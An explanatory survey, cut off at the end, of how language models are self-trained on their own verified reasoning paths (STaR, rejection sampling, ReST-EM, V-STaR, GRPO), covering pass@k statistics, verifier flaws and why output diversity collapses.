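# Self-training of language models on their own reasoning: why it plateaus and what diversity methods change

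## Reasoning paths, verifiers and repeated sampling

Self-training on reasoning improves a language model by training it on its own writing. The model attempts a large set of problems, a program checks the results, and developers train the model on the attempts that pass. This has become a standard way to improve models at mathematics and programming because worked solutions by human experts are scarce and expensive, while a model can produce as many attempts as its owner will pay for. However, improvement tends to stall. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) noted in *B-STAR* that earlier systems stopped improving after three to five rounds of sampling and retraining, and in their own runs the correct solutions became increasingly similar.

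The explanations for this rest on a few ideas about probability, and a toy problem is enough to introduce them. Four boxes hold three cups each. One cup in every box has a crack. How many cups are undamaged? A model might write any of these:

- 4 × 3 = 12 cups. 4 of them have cracks. 12 − 4 = 8.
- 3 − 1 = 2 good cups in each box. 4 × 2 = 8.
- 4 × 3 = 12 cups. 12 − 1 = 11.

A reasoning path is the step-by-step text before the final answer (also called a rationale, trace, trajectory or chain of thought). Counting all the cups first works, and so does counting the good cups in each box. The path that ends in 11 is wrong because it doesn't account for the cracked cup in every box.

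### How a model writes a path

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the next token. The first token can affect which method the path uses. After "4", the path will probably go on to count all the cups, while after "3" it will probably work out what one box contains. The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over all the paths it may write for a given problem. A rollout is one path sampled from the policy during training.

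Temperature controls how random the draws are. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature, T, before turning them into probabilities, which raises the ratio between any two token probabilities to the power 1/T. Suppose "4" has probability 0.8 and "3" has 0.2, a ratio of 4 to 1. At T = 0.5 the ratio becomes 16 to 1, and "3" comes up about 6% of the time. At T = 2 it becomes 2 to 1, and "3" comes up a third of the time. The best setting depends on how many attempts the model gets. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's early code-writing model Codex, found that one small model did best at T = 0.2 with a single attempt and at T = 0.8 with a hundred.

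Fine-tuning on a text adjusts the model's parameters to make each token slightly more likely, given the tokens before it. These small changes compound over a long path. If a path has 200 tokens with probability 0.98 each, the whole path has probability 1.8%, and raising each token to 0.99 raises that to 13%. Because probabilities sum to one, other paths must become less likely in total, and some of those may also be correct. The model uses the same parameters for every other problem, so training on a problem about cups can change what it writes about trains.

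Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is the sum of −q log q over the options, where q is each option's probability. Suppose the policy gives probability 0.5 to counting all the cups, 0.1 to counting per box and 0.4 to the wrong path, with all the wordings of each path grouped together. The entropy is then 1.36 bits, using base-2 logarithms. If training shifts the first two probabilities to 0.59 and 0.01, entropy falls to 1.04 bits. The model is still right 60% of the time, but it now almost never counts per box.

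A strategy is a general way of attacking problems that many paths share. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) identify a strategy by how a path represents the problem and by its key mechanism, ignoring notation and arithmetic, so solving by algebra and trying every case are different strategies. They sampled 16 paths per question on 240 questions and had a language model group them by strategy. The starting model, meaning the model before self-training, used an average of 3.24 strategies per question, and the trained model used 2.66. These counts depend on the language model's grouping, since the two cup solutions could count as two strategies or as one with the brackets multiplied out.

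A cruder measure avoids the judgement by comparing only the first calculation in each path (4 × 3 or 3 − 1 for the cups). *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) reports it for a 7-billion-parameter model before and after training on verifier marks, with 256 samples per problem on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The number of different first calculations per problem fell from 8.98 to 2.20 after training. The share of problems solved at least once fell only from 100% to 97.5%, so a model can lose most of its variety on easy problems with little effect on its score.

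### What a verifier checks

The verifier is the program that marks a path correct or incorrect. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, define it as a fixed function that takes a problem and a path and returns 1 or 0. For mathematics, it returns 1 when the final answer matches the answer key. For code, it returns 1 when the program passes a set of unit tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. The verifier does not check the reasoning. An attempt at the cups problem that calculates 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 gets full marks because the final answer is right, even though the reasoning is nonsense, and training makes that path more likely just as it would a sound solution.

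*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looks at cases where a 4-billion-parameter model trained on final answers alone reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, and sorts the flaws into six kinds. The most common, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x when x might be zero. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, like cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. In 21 more, the derivation made no progress, but the model then stated the right number anyway. Memorised answers probably explain some of these 21, because when the model had to answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its top 64 candidates for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME 2024, a set of American competition problems, the model scored 26.7% with 1,024 attempts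 per problem when sound reasoning was also required, 31.2 points below its score on answers alone.

Hand checks on easier problems give much better results. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, graded 105 paths with correct answers on GSM8K and found over 90% of them sound. Yue and colleagues checked GSM8K problems that their starting model got right less than 5% of the time, where luck should matter most, and found at least one sound path for 24 of 25. On comparably hard AIME problems, they found one for 5 of 6. These samples are small, and "at least one sound path" is a lenient test. Still, a right answer seems to be good evidence of right reasoning on school mathematics and noticeably weaker evidence on competition problems. One response is to grade the reasoning as well as the answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable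 Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give credit only when the answer is right and a second language model accepts the reasoning, though that second model also makes mistakes.

Verifiers also reject correct solutions. Brown and colleagues ran the test suites in CodeContests, a dataset of programming problems, on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. For 35 of 122 problems, some of those solutions failed.

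### Many attempts at one problem

Let p be the probability that a single attempt at a problem is correct, which is the total probability that the policy gives to all its correct paths. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of the per-problem pass@k values, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Coverage is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in a large, stated number of attempts.

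Nobody knows p, so researchers estimate pass@k from n samples, of which c are correct. Plugging c/n into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues used this instead, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct path. If one of four samples is correct, three of the six possible pairs miss it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. The plug-in formula gives 0.44. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, prove that the estimator is unbiased, meaning right on average, because each group of k samples is a fair trial of k attempts and the formula averages over all such groups. They also show that no unbiased estimator exists when n is smaller than k, so an unbiased estimate for 1,024 attempts requires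 at least 1,024 samples per problem.

How much does pass@k gain when p rises slightly? Differentiating the formula with respect to p gives the slope, k(1 − p)^(k−1). At k = 256 the numbers look like this:

| p (= pass@1) | pass@256 | slope at k = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.025 | 250 |
| 0.001 | 0.226 | 198 |
| 0.01 | 0.924 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | below 0.000000001 |

In 256 attempts, a model is very likely to solve a problem it gets right once in a hundred tries, but it will almost never solve one it gets right once in ten thousand. Once the success rate per attempt, p, exceeds about 0.1, raising it further adds almost nothing because the score is already near its maximum. Scores for large numbers of attempts (k) therefore depend almost entirely on the hardest problems in the set. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in data from 128 competition-style problems in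 *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. On each problem, the shortfall from a perfect score shrank exponentially with more attempts, but the average over problems improved far more slowly because a small group of problems had tiny p.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that most training effort goes to problems where pass@k at large k has almost no room to improve. Suppose one of a problem's eight training rollouts is correct. If we take p, the chance that a single rollout is correct, to be 1/8, pass@256 is already within about 10^−15 of 1, so more training on that problem cannot meaningfully raise it. The conclusion holds even though eight rollouts give only a rough estimate of p. A problem with p = 0.01, for example, still has some room to improve and yields at least one success in eight rollouts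 about 8% of the time.

Lucky guesses also raise scores when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random each time would have a 0.64 probability of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) reports that an untrained starting model reached a perfect score, given 8,192 attempts, on a set of probability questions with only 30 possible answers. The paper proposes reporting the share of problems that a model solves in at least some fixed fraction of its attempts, which lucky guesses cannot inflate much. Length limits also distort the figures, because an unfinished path counts as wrong. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, found that at a limit of 8,000 tokens, one starting model ran out of space on 30.6% of its attempts and a model trained from it on 12.2%.

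### Why the two scores can part ways

On a single problem, pass@1 and pass@k move in the same direction, since both rise with p, the probability that one sample is correct. Their averages over several problems can move in opposite directions. If a benchmark has two problems, with p = 0.5 on one and 0.01 on the other, pass@1 is 0.255 and pass@256 is 0.96. If training changes the two values to 0.8 and 0.0001, pass@1 rises to 0.40 and pass@256 falls to 0.51.

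Real models behave like this on some problems. Yang describes two AIME problems that a starting model solved equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. This can happen because the model uses the same parameters for both problems, so a change that helps on one can hurt on the other. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite case in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*. Training aimed at pass@k weights each problem by the slope k(1 − p)^(k−1), which favours hard problems. If progress on those hurts performance on easier ones, pass@1 falls while pass@k rises.

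However, training can raise both pass@1 and pass@k at large k. On a planning task where success was initially rare, Cheng and colleagues found that training raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. Researchers still disagree about what to conclude from large-k results about a model's abilities.

Whether a model can learn from its own correct paths something it could not already do depends partly on what "could not" means. A language model gives almost every token some probability, so p, its chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is almost never exactly zero. Brown and colleagues point out that any model that gives every sequence some probability would solve every problem with unlimited samples. Repeated failure doesn't show that p is zero either, because a problem with p = 0.003 will go unsolved in 1,024 attempts about one time in twenty. "Could not" therefore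 has to mean "did not in a given number of attempts". On that reading, raising the success rate on a problem from one in ten thousand to one in two would count as a new ability for anyone using the model. But a model that trains only on its own correct paths has to find that rare success before it can learn from it.

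## The rejection-sampling loop

Rejection sampling means discarding a model's incorrect reasoning paths and training on the rest. *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) made this a loop in which each round's trained model generates the next round's training data. The experiments used GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model that is very weak by current standards, but the loop has changed little since. Most of its successors fix particular weaknesses in it.

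### One round of STaR

A round starts with few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples before each problem (ten, on one of the datasets). The model tends to copy their format, writing out steps before its answer.

The model then attempts each problem once by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step instead of drawing at random. On the cups problem, a model that favours counting all the cups would write that solution every time, so the per-box solution would never enter the training data. The software then deletes the paths that the verifier marks incorrect.

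A failed problem adds nothing to the training set, so progress ends when the model stops solving new problems. STaR addresses this with rationalization, in which the model retries each failed problem with the correct answer in the prompt and writes reasoning that leads to it. If the reasoning ends in the right answer, STaR deletes the hint and stores the reasoning as if the model had found it unaided. Working backwards from an answer is easier than finding it, so this brings harder problems into the training set.

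The filter barely tests these paths, because a model that already has the answer can write nonsense and then copy the answer out. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tried rationalization in preliminary experiments and got many more solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning. Later hint-based methods also have to manage this risk.

To finish the round, developers fine-tune the original model, rather than the latest one, on the collected paths. They use the latest model only to generate those paths. Zelikman and colleagues restarted from the original model to limit overfitting, where a model fits the quirks of its training problems and gets worse at new ones.

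On addition of numbers with up to five digits, GPT-J reached 89.5% after 16 rounds. A version trained on 10,000 examples without written steps got 76.3%. Rationalization sped this up a lot: accuracy on two-digit sums went from under 1% to 32% in one round. Without it, the model generally had to master sums of one length before it made progress on the next. The other two datasets were CommonsenseQA, which has five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and GSM8K:

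| GPT-J, accuracy in % | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting with worked steps | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 10.7 |

The CommonsenseQA result nearly matched the 73.0% scored by GPT-3, which was about 30 times larger and trained on answers alone. The GSM8K result is less impressive. Only about a quarter of the training problems entered the training set, and rationalization supplied 0.5%. The 10.7% also came after ten extra rounds, so rationalization may not have caused the difference.

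Zelikman and colleagues tried to find more correct paths by sampling at higher temperatures (0.5 and 0.7) instead of using rationalization, but the resulting models were worse than those trained with neither method. More random sampling produced more right answers from wrong reasoning, and on addition the written steps became gibberish.

### Why filtering is a policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods are reinforcement learning algorithms that adjust a model's parameters in the direction that most increases its expected reward. STaR's filter makes its fine-tuning updates similar to policy-gradient updates.

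Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model writes path y for problem x, and let r(x,y) be the verifier's mark, 1 or 0. The expected reward on the problem is the model's success rate per attempt:

S(x) = Σ p(y|x) r(x,y), summed over all paths y

Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest. The marks don't depend on the parameters, so ∇S(x) = Σ r(x,y) ∇p(y|x). The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇p = p ∇log p, and substituting this in gives

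∇S(x) = Σ p(y|x) r(x,y) ∇log p(y|x)

This is the average of r ∇log p over paths that the model itself samples. Incorrect paths have r = 0 and contribute nothing, while each correct path has r = 1 and contributes ∇log p(y|x), the direction in which fine-tuning on that path moves the parameters. Discarding the incorrect paths and fine-tuning on the correct ones is therefore a policy-gradient step with a reward of 1 or 0. An incorrect path loses probability only because correct paths gain it.

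Fine-tuning on the kept reasoning paths exactly matches a policy-gradient update only if the training step is small, it starts from the model that wrote the paths, and the paths were sampled at random. STaR decodes greedily, takes many training steps on one batch and starts again from the original model, so it only approximates a policy gradient, but it needs only ordinary fine-tuning software.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

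Because the verifier checks only the final answer, some bad reasoning passes the filter. The amount depends on how easy the answer is to guess. Suppose a model reasons soundly to the right answer on 40% of attempts and guesses on the other 60%. With true/false questions, half the guesses are right, so 70% of attempts pass and 43% of those are guesses. With five options, guesses make up 23% of what passes. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, they make up about 0.15%.

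Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) encountered the true/false case in *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models*. They ran two rounds of STaR on Meta's open model LLaMA 13B, using 200 logic problems that ask whether a statement follows from a list of assumptions. Training on every reasoning path that reached the right answer gave no meaningful improvement.

They then added a tool called LogicGuide. The model first translates the assumptions into formal logic. Whenever it signals that it is about to draw an inference, the tool restricts its next words to conclusions that a theorem prover can derive. With LogicGuide, training on every path that reached a right answer raised accuracy from 72% to 80% in one round. Some of those paths still contained a few valid steps followed by a guess, and training only on paths that the prover certified raised accuracy to as much as 86%. The prover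 cannot check the translation into logic, but mistakes there usually left the model unable to prove anything, and only 1.6% of guided solutions formally derived a wrong answer. This is good evidence that flawed paths held STaR back on these problems, though few subjects translate into formal logic so easily.

Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *RL-STaR*, prove that the loop can remove bad reasoning by itself under strong assumptions. Their simplest case has two steps with two options each, and two wrong steps cancel out to give the right answer. If the model gets each step right 60% of the time, both steps are right in 36% of paths and both are wrong in 16%. The filter therefore keeps 52% of paths, and 69% of those are sound. A model that copies the kept paths exactly gets each step right 69% of the time. Two more rounds raise this to 84% and then 96%, and the flawed paths gradually disappear.

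The starting model needs some skill for this to work. The general theorem covers any number of steps but allows at most one to be at chance level. If one of the two steps is at 50% and the other at 60%, both steps are right in 60% of the kept paths, and improvement starts from there. If both are at 50%, half the kept paths are sound and half are flawed, so training on them changes nothing. This fits an earlier result in which Zelikman and colleagues could not get the loop started with GPT-2, a smaller and older model, even on addition.

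The proof also assumes that each step depends only on the one before it, whereas a real model uses the question and everything written since. Chang and colleagues show that this breaks the guarantee. If the second step can also depend on the question, the model can learn to follow a wrong first step with the right answer every time. Every path then passes the filter, so accuracy is perfect but the filter cannot remove the bad first step. Chang and colleagues argue that real models rely mostly on recent steps and so come close to meeting the assumption, but the theorem does not show that the loop repairs reasoning in practice.

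### Many samples in one round

One greedy path per problem provides little training data. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, drew 100 samples per problem and ran a single round, which they called rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT). They first fine-tuned LLaMA models on the human solutions in GSM8K, then sampled from those models at a temperature of 0.7. They discarded any path with a wrong answer or a miscalculated equation, and kept only one path for each distinct list of equations. They then fine-tuned the pre-trained models on the human solutions and the remaining paths together.

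That temperature had hurt STaR. It probably worked here because these models could already solve at least a third of the test problems, compared with 3% for GPT-J, so their right answers were much less likely to be accidental. Checking the calculations probably helped too, by removing some of the accidental ones that remained.

| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after training on human solutions (%) | 35.9 | 43.0 | 54.6 |
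| Accuracy after RFT (%) | 41.7 | 49.1 | 54.5 |
| Correct paths per problem, of 100 | 53.3 | 62.5 | 88.7 |
| Distinct correct paths per problem | 5.25 | 5.26 | 2.78 |

The largest model produced the most correct paths but gained nothing from training on them. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the model had fitted the training problems so closely that it kept repeating itself. Even the count of distinct paths overstates their diversity, because 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 count as different. Keeping all the duplicates gave about the same accuracy as removing them but took much more training compute, which suggests that the repeats carried almost no information. Repetition also reduced the benefit of further sampling. For the 7B model, going from 50 samples to 100 raised the number of distinct paths only from 3.94 to 5.25. Pooling paths from several models worked better and raised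 LLaMA 7B's accuracy to 49.3%, though the model was then no longer learning only from itself.

### ReST-EM

Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined RFT's many samples with STaR's repeated rounds. They named the method ReST-EM after ReST, an earlier method, and expectation-maximization, a standard statistical procedure for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. In ReST-EM, the hidden part is the reasoning that leads to a correct answer.

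The aim is to raise log S(x), the logarithm of the success rate. Take any distribution q(y|x) over correct paths. Multiplying and dividing by q gives

log S(x) = log Σ q(y|x) · [r(x,y) p(y|x) / q(y|x)]

The sum is an average under q, and the log of an average is never less than the average of the logs (Jensen's inequality). So

log S(x) ≥ Σ q(y|x) log [r(x,y) p(y|x) / q(y|x)]

The right-hand side is a lower bound on log S(x), and the method raises it in two alternating steps.

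The **E-step** holds the model fixed and chooses the q that makes the bound as high as possible. The two sides are equal when the bracket has the same value for every path that q allows, which means q(y|x) = r(x,y) p(y|x) / S(x). If the model gives the two correct cup solutions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 and the wrong one 0.4, then q gives them 5/6, 1/6 and 0. Sampling from the model and deleting the failures draws paths from exactly this distribution.

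The **M-step** holds q fixed and updates the model. Only log p(y|x) depends on the model's parameters, so this step maximizes Σ q(y|x) log p(y|x), which is ordinary fine-tuning on the kept paths.

After the E-step the bound equals log S(x), and the M-step can only raise it. If both steps were exact, the sum of log S(x) over the training problems could never fall. This guarantee does not extend to problems outside the training set.

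Working with log S differs from the policy gradient in a way that matters in practice. Since ∇log S = ∇S / S, it gives extra weight to problems with a low success rate, and an exact M-step would give every solved problem the same total weight. Keeping every correct sample doesn't equalize the weights. With 32 attempts each, a problem with a 90% success rate yields about 29 correct samples and one with a 5% success rate yields one or two. To stop easy problems from dominating, Singh and colleagues kept at most 10 correct samples per problem, which cuts the ratio from about 18 to 1 to about 6 to 1.

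They drew 32 samples for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 64 for each of 2,342 programming problems from the APPS dataset. In each round they retrained the original model, as in STaR. They also tried continuing from the latest model, which did about as well on APPS but much worse on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. So starting from the original model seems to protect general skill more than skill at the training task.

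On MATH, Google's PaLM 2-L model scored 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. When Singh and colleagues instead drew three times as many samples from the starting model and trained once, the model scored 40.3%. Multiple rounds probably did better because the model from round one solves problems that the starting model rarely does, so the same number of attempts covers more of the training set. The gap is small, though, and these runs are noisy enough that, in another test, training on 4,000 problems gave a slightly worse result than training on 2,000.

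On APPS, nearly all the gain came in the first round. In the second, test accuracy fell while accuracy on the training problems kept rising. The model was overfitting, and the small number of training problems probably made this worse, because each round adds new solutions but no new problems.

ReST-EM also raised pass@k above the starting model's at every k that Singh and colleagues tested, usually by the most at k = 1. With 64 samples and a majority vote on the answer, the trained model scored 48.8% on MATH and the starting model 44.0%. At least for this model and these values of k, a few rounds of training did not lower the success rate over repeated attempts, even though solutions tend to become more alike over successive rounds.

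Two other results help explain why the method works. When Singh and colleagues trained PaLM 2-L on one solution to each of about 5,000 problems, it learned more from its own solutions than from human ones, perhaps because its own were closer to what it would write anyway. The larger PaLM 2 model also gained slightly more on MATH than the smaller one (6.3 points against 5.9), whereas with RFT smaller models gained more. MATH is harder than GSM8K, and ReST-EM did not first train its models on human solutions to the same problems, so its larger model had less opportunity to memorize them.

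### Using the wrong paths

All of these methods discard the failed solutions, which make up most of the model's output on hard problems. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used them to train a second model to judge solutions. The paper calls this model a verifier, but "judge" is clearer here because the model has no answer key and can make mistakes.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the judge on pairs of correct and incorrect paths for the same problem. Each path y for a problem x gets a score, β log [V(y|x) / G(y|x)], where V is the judge, G is a fixed reference model and β is a constant. Training widens the gap between the correct path's score and the incorrect one's. At test time, the main model writes many candidate solutions, and the software returns the one the judge gives the highest probability.

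Hosseini and colleagues ran V-STaR for three rounds on LLaMA 2 and Code Llama models, drawing 16 samples per problem in each round. At test time, the judge picked from 64 candidates per problem. Accuracy was 6 to 17 points higher than with earlier self-training and judging methods on mathematics, and 4 to 12 points higher on programming. The comparison with plain STaR is uneven, because STaR made only one attempt at each test problem. However, V-STaR also beat a judge and a main model trained on the same number of samples collected in one round. Later rounds supplied wrong answers that were more useful for training the judge.

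V-STaR's judge did little to improve the loop itself. Using it to choose which correct solutions to train on gave no substantial gain, and a fourth round on programming problems added only 0.3 points. V-STaR mostly helps a developer pick among solutions the model can already write.

### Self-training of long-reasoning models in 2026

STaR, RFT, ReST-EM and V-STaR all worked with models that wrote short solutions. Current reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before answering, and developers may use rejection sampling as one stage among several. In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, a July 2026 report on a model for physical-world agents, rejection sampling comes between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model from the earlier stage writes the reasoning paths, and filtering leaves about a million of them. The developers then train a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on these paths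 before reinforcement learning resumes. Starting from a fresh copy is the same precaution as in STaR. To screen out lucky guesses, the filter favours problems on which the samples agree about the answer, which probably also favours easy problems.

For agents, which are models that act through tools, the filter can check much more than the answer. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) trains agents that talk while they work. The method draws four attempts per scenario and keeps those that are correct, follow the required format, don't speak their private reasoning aloud and don't talk too much before finishing. A second round did not clearly help. One of the two scores for the final version fell from 72.0 to 70.0 and the other rose from 63.5 to 68.5, with margins of error of six or seven points either way.

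Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) reran the older methods on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models in *Better, Faster*. The models had first been trained on 1,000 long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, so they were not entirely self-taught. Their average accuracy on GSM8K and MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, started at 62.5%. Three rounds of STaR raised it to 64.8%, and three rounds of ReST-EM raised it to 69.7%. RFT drew as many samples as ReST-EM in a single round and reached 67.4%, so repeated rounds again beat one large batch. STaR did worst on MedQA, where guessing was easy. It lowered the smallest model's score from 38.1% to 36.0% in the first round, and the score was only 38.5% after three.

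The imbalance towards easy problems also persists. When the 7-billion-parameter model made ten attempts at each of about 8,300 MedQA questions, it failed every attempt on more than 500 of them, and most of the training paths came from easy questions. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes more attempts at hard problems, for example 2 at first, then 10 and finally 100 at those that remain difficult. Zhong and colleagues instead reuse failed attempts. Their software looks for a point where a path had already reached the right answer before going wrong, cuts the path there and has the model answer immediately. This cannot help when no attempt reaches the right answer at any point, but it raised the smallest model's accuracy on MedQA after one round from 41.6% to 44.5%. Using the correct answer to guide new attempts, much as rationalization does, left accuracy at 41.6%.

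Overlong paths are a newer problem. A path can reach the answer early, keep checking and repeating itself for thousands of tokens, and still be scored as correct. Zhong and colleagues found that training on the most repetitive correct path for each question made the model less accurate and more long-winded than training on a random correct path. Always choosing the shortest path reduced both length and accuracy. Their full method, which salvages failed paths and filters out repetitive ones, reached an average of 71.3% after three rounds, with 42% fewer tokens than at the start.

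Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, measured wasted reasoning by interrupting Qwen3.5-9B every 2,048 tokens and forcing it to answer. On hard problems, 54% of its reasoning came after its answer had stopped changing. To reduce token use rather than improve accuracy, Lorup then ran two rounds of rejection sampling with four attempts per problem, kept the two shortest correct attempts and added a small share of answers that the model had worked out from all four. On 8,983 new problems, the trained model used 34% fewer tokens and scored 82.0%, compared with 82.2% before training.

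The saving came with worse performance on problems that need long reasoning. When Lorup let unfinished attempts continue to 80,000 tokens, the trained model solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 hard problems than the starting model, with competition mathematics accounting for 15 of the 25. Training attempts were limited to about 8,000 tokens, while the starting model used an average of 27,000 on competition problems. The training data therefore excluded the longest successful solutions, which may explain part of the drop.

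## Online reinforcement learning as a continuous version of the loop

In a rejection-sampling loop, one version of the model writes all the paths for a round before training on them starts. Late in a long round, the model in training may write quite differently from the version that produced its data. Shorter rounds reduce this mismatch. Zeng and colleagues note that the loop becomes online learning when the rounds are short and each one carries over the optimizer from the previous round. The optimizer, the software that turns gradients into parameter changes, usually keeps running averages of recent gradients, which a restart would discard.

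Online training comes much closer to an exact policy gradient than STaR did, but it loses the protection STaR got from restarting from the original model.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared ordinary RFT with an online version on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The two did about equally well early on, and then the online version pulled clearly ahead. The similar early results make sense because the current model still writes much the same reasoning paths as the starting model, so fresh samples add little.

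Fresh samples may matter less for larger models. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five. Online training beat DPO, which used a fixed dataset, by 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters but by 6.7 points at 14 billion. Part of the gap at 1.5 billion arose because the DPO-trained model gave a readable answer only 43% of the time.

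Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is online training that uses the verifier's mark as the reward. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced.

### One GRPO update

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), compares each path's reward with a prediction from a second network, often about as large as the model itself. GRPO drops that network and compares attempts at the same problem with each other:

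1. The current policy writes a group of rollouts for each problem in the batch.
2. The verifier marks each rollout 1 or 0.
3. The software subtracts the group's mean mark from each rollout's mark.
4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's marks. This gives the rollout's advantage, which applies to every token in it.
5. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one, within a limit on how far each can move.

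Suppose one of eight rollouts is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331 ≈ +2.65, and each wrong one gets −0.125 / 0.331 ≈ −0.38. If seven of the eight are correct, each correct rollout gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. Rare outcomes therefore get the largest push per rollout, whether they are successes or failures. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

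Subtracting the mean reward reduces noise in the update without changing its average direction. The probabilities of all paths sum to 1, so Σ p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x) = Σ ∇p(y|x) = 0, and a constant subtracted from every reward drops out of the average. (The group mean includes the rollout's own reward, but this only shrinks the average update slightly.) Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each problem counts. If you add up the absolute values of all eight advantages, the total for a group with one success is 66% of the total for an evenly split group. Without the division, it would be 44%.

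The limit in step 5 exists because one batch usually feeds several updates. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report that made GRPO standard, describes generating 8,192 rollouts at a time and splitting them into 16 updates, so all but the first update used paths from a slightly older model. GRPO corrects for this with the ratio ρ of a token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. For a token with advantage A, the update maximizes

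min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, a token in a correct path that started at probability 0.50 earns nothing more for rising above 0.60. In a wrong path, the pressure on it stops at 0.40. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, often the starting model, and both the limit and the penalty affect how varied the model's output stays.

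Like rejection sampling, GRPO can reinforce only what the model samples. If the model solves a problem once in ten thousand attempts on average, a group of eight attempts contains a success less than 0.1% of the time. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (Shi, Chen et al., 2026) describes training as stagnating when groups contain no correct path. Online training can get around this if practice on other problems raises the model's success rate on the hard problem before it next comes up.

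### Learning from correct and incorrect paths

GRPO also differs from rejection sampling in that it directly lowers the probability of wrong paths. In principle this should change very little, because the probabilities of being right and being wrong sum to 1, so raising one lowers the other. With unlimited samples and tiny steps, rewarding only correct paths would move the model in the same direction as penalizing only incorrect ones.

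Real runs use only a handful of rollouts, so the update depends on which paths happen to be sampled. In the cups example, the policy gave probability 0.5 to counting all the cups, 0.1 to counting per box and 0.4 to the wrong path. The following figures assume that each path is a single choice and that the update is one gradient step of size 1 on the raw scores. Rewarding a sample of the common solution cuts the per-box solution from 10% to 7.6%, although it is also correct. Penalizing a sample of the wrong path lowers the per-box solution only to 9.6%. It also raises the total chance of a right answer slightly more, from 60% to 81%, compared with 77% when the common solution is rewarded.

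*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) derives the same pattern for individual tokens. Rewarding a token lowers the scores of all other tokens, while penalizing it raises their scores in proportion to their current probabilities. The penalties also stop once the model no longer makes mistakes on a problem.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, using 7,500 MATH problems and eight rollouts per problem. One run trained only on correct rollouts and another only on incorrect ones. A "weighted" run used both but gave correct rollouts a tenth of the weight of incorrect ones.

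| Scores in % | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
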